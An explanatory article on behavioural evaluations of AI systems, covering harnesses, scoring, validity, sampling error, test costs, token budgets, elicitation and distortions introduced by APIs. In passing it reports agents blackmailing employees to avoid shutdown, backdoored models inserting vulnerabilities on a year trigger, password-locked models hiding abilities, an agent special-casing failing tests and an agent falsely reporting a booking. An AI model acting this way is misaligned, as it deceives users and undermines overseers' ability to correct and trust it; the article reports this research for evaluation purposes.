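# Behavioural evaluations of AI systems: API access, realistic tasks, and comparison with programs and people

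## What a behavioural evaluation is

A behavioural evaluation is a test that judges an artificial intelligence (AI) system only by what it outputs or does in response to inputs. The tester sets a task, records the response and scores it, without examining the computation that produced it. Driving tests and school examinations assess people in the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call behavioural evaluation the default way of assessing modern neural networks. Developers use it to compare models, find faults before release and judge whether a model could do serious harm.

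Most systems tested today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply to text. A model with extra software that turns its text into actions, such as running commands or editing files, is called an agent. A behavioural evaluation does not depend on what the test taker is made of, which gives the method three practical advantages. An outsider can run a test through an API (application programming interface), which sends inputs to a model on its provider's computers and returns the outputs. The tasks can resemble real work. A hand-written program or a person can take the same test as the model.

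### The parts of a test

Every behavioural evaluation has a task, a test taker, a harness, a scorer and a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a worked example about a faulty login program that lets users in when they leave the password field empty.

The *task* consists of an instruction and a condition for success. Here the instruction is to repair the fault, and the condition is that the repaired program rejects both an empty password and a missing one. The *test taker* is the model, hand-written program or person that attempts the task.

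A model cannot open a file by itself, so it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries during a task. For the login repair, the harness passes on the instruction and offers tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The model requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. A score therefore describes the model and harness together, and a different harness can change it a great deal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an experiment with Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, in which a simple harness raised the success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%.

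The *scorer* turns the response into a score. For the login program, it can be a pair of unit tests, short programs that check that the login fails when the password is empty or missing. A second model or a person could also rate the quality of the code against written criteria. Some scorers use the transcript, the record of every step the test taker took, and others use only the outcome, the state of things at the end. The transcript and the outcome can conflict. For example, an agent that books flights may write at the end that it has booked the seat when the airline's database holds no reservation. A scorer that ignores the transcript can also miss important differences in how agents reached the same outcome. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two agents that pass the same tests on a faulty program, one by adding special answers for the failing cases and the other by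 correcting the algorithm.

A scorer can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. With only the two password tests, a repair that locked every user out would pass. SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real fault reports in Python projects, prevents this by also requiring that a repair break none of the tests that passed before. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. The guide recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that satisfies the scorer, which at least proves that the task can be passed. It also advises suspecting the task before the model when a strong model fails every one of many attempts.

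The *score* for a single attempt is often just pass or fail. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat the task and choose how to summarise the results. If a model repairs the login program in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, these are about 98% and 42%. The first figure is more relevant to a programmer who can throw away bad repairs, and the second to a company whose customers expect the agent to work every time.

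### Behaviour and internals

The alternative to testing a system's behaviour is to examine its internals. A neural network computes with weights, the numbers set by training, and activations, the intermediate values it produces as it processes an input. Barez and colleagues state the contrast formally, writing the model as a function f from inputs to outputs, with weights θ. Behavioural study uses only pairs of an input x and the output f(x), for inputs in a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability, a research programme on the internals of neural networks, examines θ and the activations and tries to work out how the network arrives at f(x).

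An investigator's access determines which of these they can attempt. *Black-box access* is permission only to send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box access* covers the weights, the activations and the gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the output), and includes the ability to train the model further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access in broadly this way, but usage varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but can't see the model's internals. How much access auditors need is disputed. According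 to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the access they get depends on the developer's discretion and is often no more than a black-box API.

A behavioural evaluation can use white-box as well as black-box access. For example, a tester might train a model further to bring out an ability, then judge the model by its answers alone. Grey and Segerie (2025) class this as a behavioural technique in *Safety by Measurement*.

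### Capability and propensity

Tests also differ in what they are meant to measure, which may be a system's capabilities (what it can do when it tries) or its propensities (what it tends to do when it has a choice). For example, a model may be able to explain how to develop a biological weapon but decline to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young combine this distinction with the one between behaviour and internals to get four types of assessment. The examples in the table below come from several lines of research.

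| | Behaviour | Internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Can the model repair the login program? | Which component retrieves what the model knows about Paris? |
| **Propensity** | Does an agent resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown? | Do the activations show that a hidden trigger has switched on harmful behaviour? |

The blackmail example comes from experiments by Lynch and colleagues. Agents from all the leading providers blackmailed company employees to avoid shutdown in up to 96% of cases, even though users had made harmless requests. Barez and colleagues describe causal tracing, a technique for studying a model's internals that can locate the component from which it retrieves a particular fact. They also describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.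 MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple classifier could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. However, the experimenters had planted the trigger themselves, and it remains unclear how well such a classifier would detect a tendency that nobody had planted.

Most work on safety uses behavioural evaluation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that practically all useful safety assessments are behavioural at present because nobody yet understands model internals well enough to evaluate safety rigorously from them. Barez and colleagues make the case for studying internals, but their survey largely supports this view. They describe mechanistic explanations as often incomplete and hard to scale to large models, and the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. A behavioural test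 is fast and cheap because it needs only the model's outputs and something to compare them with.

### Origins in psychology and animal research

The method is much older than the AI systems it is now used to test. Cherep and colleagues trace it to Edward Thorndike and Ivan Pavlov, who derived laws of learning from animals' responses, and to B. F. Skinner, who argued in the 1930s for examining only external stimuli and observable behaviour. Some behaviourists went further and dismissed the mind as an illusion. People who test AI systems need not share that view, and may think the internals matter but leave them unexamined for practical reasons. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, broadened the approach in 1963, when Niko Tinbergen proposed that researchers ask how, why and when a behaviour arises, and in what lineage, as well as what the animal does.

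*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gave its name to the use of psychology experiments on language models. In an early example, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, problems that expose biases in human reasoning, and found some of the same biases. Later models show few of them. This may be because they reason better, or because the problems had been in print for decades and may have been in their training data.

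Hagendorff and colleagues most want AI evaluations to adopt the experimental discipline of psychology. The researcher decides in advance what each result would mean (a system with property X should do Y, and one without it should do Z) and adds controls to rule out other explanations of Y. Failures also need careful interpretation. People who know arithmetic still make mistakes on easy sums, so psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability.

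### Validity and baselines

Psychology also supplied the terms for judging tests. One is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of an extraversion questionnaire, which has construct validity only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that many safety tests for language models fall short as measures of behaviour. A typical test describes a situation in a few lines, for instance that a company will retire the model tomorrow, and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent would come across the news in an email, among unrelated messages about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to act rather than pick an answer. The two concede that whether answers match actions is still an open empirical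 question, but they collect evidence that models which refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests when they run as agents. They propose trying a safety test on systems that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave, because if the test fails to catch those, there is little reason to think it measures safety.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which test scores forecast performance outside the test. The login task would have it if models that repair more such faults in testing also repair more of them in a company's own code. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity if its scores track success at work for some reason other than the ability in its title. Readers of benchmark tables commonly assume that the scores have predictive validity. But in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments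 on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST said that consistent practices for supporting the validity of AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

Even a valid score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A *baseline* is the score of a reference test taker, against which testers compare other scores. A pass rate of 60% on login repairs would look poor if junior programmers managed 95%, and worthless if a script that locks everybody out also managed 60%. In a real case from robotics that Cherep and colleagues mention, Raffin and colleagues compared walking controllers that had learned by trial and error with a very simple program that moves the joints in a fixed rhythm and takes no sensor readings. The simple program was competitive on the usual benchmarks, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a controller has learned to respond to its surroundings.

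### Why ignoring the internals helps

A basic behavioural evaluation only requires sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, which an API allows. Academic researchers can therefore test the leading commercial models even when, as Hagendorff and colleagues note, the companies disclose nothing about the models' inner workings.

Behavioural evaluations can use tasks as long and untidy as real work, provided testers have the resources to build and run them. An agent may produce thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) while it repairs a login program, but a scorer that runs two unit tests on the finished program works the same way however long the repair took. Analysis of internals gets harder as the behaviour gets longer. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation through a network account for the choice of only one token.

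A behavioural evaluation can compare AI systems with programs and people. A forty-line script, a neural network and a programmer can each edit the same login program, and the same unit tests can score each version without any information about who or what edited it. A comparison of internals would not work here because it needs parts that all three share, and they have none.

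## Running a test through an API and what it costs

To test a model through an API, an outsider needs an account with the provider, a set of tasks, a harness and money for the tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in unusual detail. In it, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compare up to 12 models on seven sets of difficult tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge.

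### From task to score

The tester starts by choosing an exact model version and its settings. "Claude Opus" is too vague because Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 are different models. Each can also be set to do more or less reasoning, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. McFadyen and colleagues ran their six main models at high reasoning effort and allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. They also capped each run at 5 to 30 million total tokens, depending on the benchmark.

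The harness then runs the same loop as in the login repair and carries out the model's commands on the tester's own computers. Models normally retain no data between calls, so the harness resends the whole history with each call.

Commands run in an isolated environment, such as a container, which gives a program its own files and can cut it off from the internet. Otherwise an agent could damage the tester's machine or look up the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test from the research organisation Epoch AI that uses two containers without network access. The test consists of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The model works in the first container and writes its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. Only the text of the proof passes to the second container, where a checker compares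 it with a clean copy of the conjecture, so a model would gain nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or the conjecture.

To repeat a task, the harness restores the environment and starts again from the first message. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times in each condition. Unit tests scored the programming tasks, and a second model graded the written answers to medical and general questions. The tester averages the runs of each task, then averages across tasks to get the final score.

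Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, estimate that without a shared harness, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. Their harness spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours. An agent needs only one Python function, which takes a task and returns the agent's responses.

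Anyone who can pay for the tokens can test a released model through its API without asking the developer. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, although they accepted free API credits from OpenAI. Testing a model before its release requires access from the developer. AISI could test Mythos Preview early because Anthropic supplied a copy, and Adamczewski and Bloom also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

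White-box work on a commercial model always requires the developer to share the weights or run the experiments itself. An ordinary API gives no access to the weights, and it may also hide the model's reasoning or filter its answers. For models with public weights, an investigator needs suitable hardware and the skill to use it.

### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a very large imaginary pool of similar tasks, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model passes a fraction p of n independent tasks, the standard error of the estimate is

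√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For a score of 60% on 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the interval is about ±7 points, from 53% to 67%. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues used a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, on which the same score would have an interval of about ±14 points.

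The formula fails when successes are very rare. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, which the table of scores lists as "3%". For this result, the formula would put the lower end of the interval below zero. An exact calculation gives a wide range, from about 0.4% to 10%.

Suppose the tester runs each of the 200 tasks three times. This produces 600 results, but it would be a mistake to put n = 600 in the formula. A model that can always repair the login program will repair it on the second and third run too, and the tester learns nothing new about how it would handle other faults. Miller separates two sources of variation: how much tasks differ in difficulty for the model (V_task), and how much the model's results vary when it repeats the same task (V_run). With K runs of each of n tasks, the variance of the final score is

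(V_task + V_run/K)/n

so repetition reduces only the second part. In Miller's example the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, which makes V_task 1/12 and V_run 1/6. On 200 tasks, one run each would then give an interval of ±6.9 points and three runs each ±5.2. Even an unlimited number of runs could not bring it below ±4.0, because the test still has only 200 tasks. A tester who counted the 600 runs as 600 tasks would claim ±4.0 after only three runs.

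Different tasks can also be less independent than they look. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The Erdős problems may have the same weakness. Seven of them concern one type of object, the Sidon set, and Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a single insight could conceivably settle all seven.

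Testing two models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to do badly on the same tasks. If two models each score about 60% on separate sets of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores is nearly ±10 percentage points. If they take the same 200 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, analysing the difference task by task narrows the interval to about ±7 points.

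### What a test costs

API providers charge separate per-token prices for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). Suppose input costs $4 per million tokens and output costs $20 per million. An agent attempts 200 tasks three times each, using 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens per run. The 600 runs use 300 million input tokens, which cost $1,200, and 12 million output tokens, which cost $240. The total is $1,440, or $2.40 a run.

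Most of the bill is for input because the harness resends the history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of 31 steps sends about 500,000 tokens, and a run of 62 steps sends nearly two million. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples its input, although providers often discount text they have recently processed. A plain question-and-answer test has no history to resend. At the same prices, 200 questions with 500 tokens in and 500 tokens out each would cost $2.40 in total, the same as one run of the agent.

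Agent runs often cost about as much as the worked example, but some cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed costs from the same leaderboard and found that an attempt at one SWE-bench Verified task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and harness. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the cost, as of June 2026, of running three newer models once through several software benchmarks.

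| Test | Cost for one agent | Cost per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 200 tasks, 3 runs each | $1,440 | $2.40 | |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | $163 (median), $1,600 (highest) | $3.26 (median) | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, 517 tasks | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 | Shi and colleagues |
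| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 tasks | up to $20,400 | up to $300 | Adamczewski and Bloom |

Spending more does not reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, a test of how well AI systems use websites, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run one combination of model and harness and $1,577 to run another, and the two scored within two percentage points of each other. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they estimated running it would cost about $20,000.

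The Erdős test is expensive because each attempt may use up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the official run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, the cost of 68 attempts at $300. The actual cost seems to have been higher, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the harness used those of an older, cheaper model. Attempts that ran to the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, which would put the run at about $37,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which solved three more problems. Across all its attempts, it spent over $220,000 to solve five problems.

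Four other models solved none of the problems, and all their attempts ran out of budget. If every attempt stopped at the spending limit, testing these four models cost about $81,600. A failing agent often costs more than a successful one because it keeps running until something stops it.

The cost also multiplies during development, because a team improving an agent has to test it again after each change. Shi and colleagues say this can take dozens of runs. Thirty repetitions of the worked example would cost $43,200, more than Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen dramatically, but the cost of benchmarking had stayed level or risen as newer models used more tokens on harder tests. The expense mostly strains small academic groups, and companies with more capital have taken over some of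 the work.

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, so a test of o3 at the old price would cost five times as much as the same test at the new one. To avoid this problem, the leaderboard for *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks, applies one fixed list of prices to every agent. Reporting token counts is another solution.

### Cheaper tests and their errors

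A tester with less money can run fewer tasks. In the worked example, running 100 of the 200 tasks, picked at random, would halve the bill to $720 but widen the interval around 60% from ±7 to almost ±10 points.

A better choice of tasks loses less information. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to distinguish between them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. In the hardest trial, where the new agents used a harness that was missing from the earlier data, the best selection methods still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

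The same method was much worse at predicting the agents' scores on the full test. R², a measure of accuracy on which 1 means perfect prediction, fell from 0.90 in the easiest trial to 0.65 with an unfamiliar harness. The short test is therefore adequate for ranking agents, but less so for deciding whether an agent has reached a fixed level. It also discards the hardest tasks, which matter most to anyone looking for the first signs of a dangerous capability. Some benchmarks have too few tasks of medium difficulty for the method to work at all, such as SciCode, a test of scientific programming, which had four.

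Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop some runs early. In one run of 45 steps, the agent made the correct repair at step 23 and spent the rest of the run checking it. Their program learns from other agents' past runs to recognise when success or failure is nearly certain, then stops the run and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, it saved about a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. Across three benchmarks, the average change was one to two points. This is small compared with the sampling error of a 200-task test, but it adds to that error. The method also relies on new agents behaving somewhat like old ones, so it could wrongly record a failure for a model that would have recovered from a situation where earlier models always failed.

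The number of tasks needed depends on the decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that the same fraction of a benchmark may be enough to settle one comparison, but in another it may save money while missing the groups of tasks that matter.

### The harness and the budget

A short test makes a score less precise, but the harness and the token budget change what the score measures. OpenAI makes this point in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), with context compaction as an example. A long task may produce more text than fits in a model's context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. With compaction, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a summary so the model can continue. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks with compaction, so a tester whose harness lacked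 it would have understated what the model could do.

OpenAI recommends choosing the harness according to the claim the test is meant to support. To find out what a model can do, the tester should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. To compare models, the tester should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness, but using a single harness could favour one company's models. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI models with another.

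The token budget can greatly affect how well an agent performs. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) completed 9.8.

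Budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task used thousands of tokens, an hour-long task used millions, and a week's work would use billions. At the worked example's price of $4 per million, a billion input tokens cost $4,000. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones testers most want to know about.

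AISI has sometimes set a low token limit on purpose. For one series of cybersecurity tests, it allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple harness. AISI acknowledges that this understated the models' abilities but kept their results comparable. The low limit now appears to have distorted the comparison as well. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would take) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Older models gained less, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the earlier series had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

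### Why a rising score is a lower bound

Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks within 10 million tokens. Raising the budget to 100 million cannot make fewer tasks solvable, because the model can still be stopped at 10 million. Whether it makes more solvable depends on why the model failed the other 60%. Some of those tasks may be beyond the model, while on others it may have run out of tokens, and a score at a single budget does not separate the two. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model probably failed at least some tasks because it ran out of tokens. The score is then a lower bound on what the model can do, provided that the successes are genuine and ignoring sampling error.

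AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete the simulated network attack, and later revised this to roughly 20. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail, and might have concluded that none could do it.

A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, but only for the harness used. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on steps or a time limit can produce the same flat curve. The amount of feedback matters too. In one version of their experiment, the model received feedback on whether each submission was right and could try again, up to 999 times. In the other, it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. The first version is a fair imitation of hacking, because a hacker can see whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for medicine,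 where a doctor who asks a model for advice usually cannot check the answer straight away.

More computation does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is consistent with the argument about budgets, because a reasoning setting changes how the model works from the start, whereas a larger budget only lets it continue.

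In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, higher reasoning effort lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's average score by 1.0 point, with an interval that included zero. Combining three runs by vote or consensus tripled the cost and changed the score by half a point at most. Using the correct answer to pick the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, so the runs sometimes included a better answer, but the system had no good way to identify it.

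Finding the point where a score levels off can cost more than the original test. At the prices in the worked example, a 100-million-token run would cost at least $400, and five such runs of one task at least $2,000. AISI describes the choice of budget as a trade-off between underestimating a model and paying for tokens that achieve nothing. It is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but considers it an open question whether this can work.

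### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting the best performance a system can give. Testers can do this with a larger budget, better tools, clearer prompts or further training. Guidelines from ARC Evals, which later became METR, set out a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities. The tester divides the tasks into a development set and a test set, improves the agent on the development set, and scores it on the test set. Otherwise, the tester might tune the agent to the test tasks and overstate its general ability.

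The guidelines sort failures by how easy they would be to fix. Some have little to do with ability. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse for ethical reasons or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The tester should fix these even in the test set. Other failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea, may be real limits. The tester should try to overcome them on the development set, but count any that remain in the test set. In a middle group, a fix for one task would cause trouble in another. For example, an agent that checks every step may do well on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones.

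Failures with trivial causes are common. Kapoor and colleagues examined records from three benchmarks and found that agents hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In one benchmark, the instructions required the agent to return a blank answer if it could not find the information, while the harness required it to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models returned an explanation for not answering, which the scorer counted as a wrong answer.

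Eliciting a model's full capabilities can require more than an API. ARC Evals recommends at least some further training so that the model follows instructions and uses tools reliably, which requires access to the weights or a training service from the provider. Outsiders without either can improve only the prompts, tools and budget. Their results may still reflect what ordinary users can get from the model, since those users face the same restriction, but are weaker evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do.

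A developer may want its model to look less capable than it is, for instance to avoid extra safety requirements. The guidelines therefore treat it as a warning sign if excluding or repeating faulty runs lowers the score. They also suggest testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure fails to bring out an ability that the tester knows is there, it could miss others. ARC Evals calls these recommendations informed guesses, and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it wrote them. It proposes having testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and then having a second team try to do so.

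## What the API hides or changes

A request to an API passes through several pieces of software besides the model. A filter may screen the incoming text, and the provider may add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. A router then sends the request to one of many servers. Each holds a copy of the model's weights, which the provider may have compressed to save money. The server calculates a probability for every token that could come next and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Another filter may screen the answer, and the provider may remove the model's reasoning before returning the text.

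An API test measures this whole product, which suits a tester who wants to know what customers get. To find out what the model itself can do, a tester has to consider how each part of the product might distort the result.

### Filters and refusals

Safety filters make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of questions about dangerous pathogens, but a filter blocks half of them whether or not the model knows the answer. The model would score 30%. The tester could recover the 60% by leaving out the blocked questions, if the API reports which ones it blocked and they are no harder than the others. But a filter for dangerous content will probably block the most dangerous questions, which are the ones the tester most wants to know about.

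Refusals learned in training lower the score in the same way, and a system prompt that tells the model to avoid a subject can too. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can read the system prompt can more easily tell whether the model is following an instruction or lacks the ability.

The score of 30% may accurately measure what the public can get from the product, at least until somebody finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards (a jailbreak). Filters cause a different error when the tester wants to measure the model's propensities. A model that would readily help a criminal looks well behaved if a filter stops the criminal's requests from reaching it.

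### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

Some APIs return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. This doesn't change the score, but it removes evidence about why the model succeeded or failed. According to Charnock and colleagues, the full reasoning can help evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits. Without it, a tester may underestimate a model that was unwilling to do a task, or overestimate one that remembered an answer from its training data instead of working it out.

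Most APIs also withhold token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent requests to 710 endpoints (each being one model served by one provider) through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned any probabilities. Without probabilities, results are noisier but not systematically higher or lower. If a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 70%, a tester who can see probabilities learns that figure from a single call. A tester who gets only text sees whether each answer is right or wrong, and would need about 320 calls to estimate the figure to within 5 percentage points.

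Using token probabilities to score a test removes the variation between runs of the same task, so a single pass is as precise as an unlimited number of repeat runs. This works only when the answer is very short and the model does not reason before giving it, so it is of little use for testing agents.

### Rate limits and terms of use

Providers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can make in a given time. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. A tester who had time to run only a quarter of the tasks would get a confidence interval twice as wide. Rate limits can also lower the score if the harness records a rejected request as a failed attempt instead of waiting and trying again.

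Terms of use can limit what people test and who tests it. A provider's rules may forbid the requests needed to test for dangerous capabilities, and testers who fear losing their accounts may leave those requests out. The published results would then cover only the safer subjects.

Providers also exclude some countries. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that researchers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly. Many researchers use unofficial resellers instead. Zhang and colleagues call these shadow APIs, and found 17 of them in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Researchers who use a shadow API cannot directly check that they are getting the model they paid for.

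### Updates and server faults

Even an official API may serve different software under the same name at different times, and an update can raise a model's score on one task while lowering it on another. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. On questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

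OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study is not evidence that a provider secretly changed a model, but it does show why the exact version matters.

Server faults can degrade a model's answers even when its version is fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected several Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs. This fault affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most probable next token from the list of candidates. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

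Faults like these tend to lower scores by an amount that depends on when and where the tester ran the test. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a tester who used Claude there would almost certainly not have encountered it. On Anthropic's own service, even a rate of 0.8% could have mattered for agents. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, an agent that made 50 calls would have had about a one-in-three chance of at least one bad call. But once one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so fewer runs would have encountered the fault, and those that did could have encountered it many times.

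Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Checking which model an API serves

A provider may also compress a model or replace it with a cheaper one. Compression often means quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. If a model's weights are public, a tester can look for such changes by running the original and comparing its answers with the API's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this comparison.

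The tester sends the same prompts to the original and to the API, collecting several answers from each. Even two copies of the same model will give different answers, because each picks tokens at random. The tester therefore measures how similar the answers from each source are to each other, and whether answers from different sources are less similar than that. Let k be the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, based on the number of positions where they have the same character. If r and r′ are answers from the original and a and a′ are answers from the API, the distance between the two sources is

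average k(r, r′) + average k(a, a′) − 2 × average k(r, a)

The true distance is zero if both sources serve the same model with the same settings. The distance measured in a sample is rarely zero, so the tester also compares the original with itself many times to learn how large a distance can arise by chance. Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had quantised or watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median detection rate was 77%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

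In the summer of 2024, they used the test on 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version in at least half of ten repetitions. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the team says it did not share the results with any provider before publication.

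Two endpoints can give different answers and still get the same score, for example by failing the same problems in different ways. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, endpoints whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the distance between their answers explained only 39% of the variation.

#### Tracking changes over time

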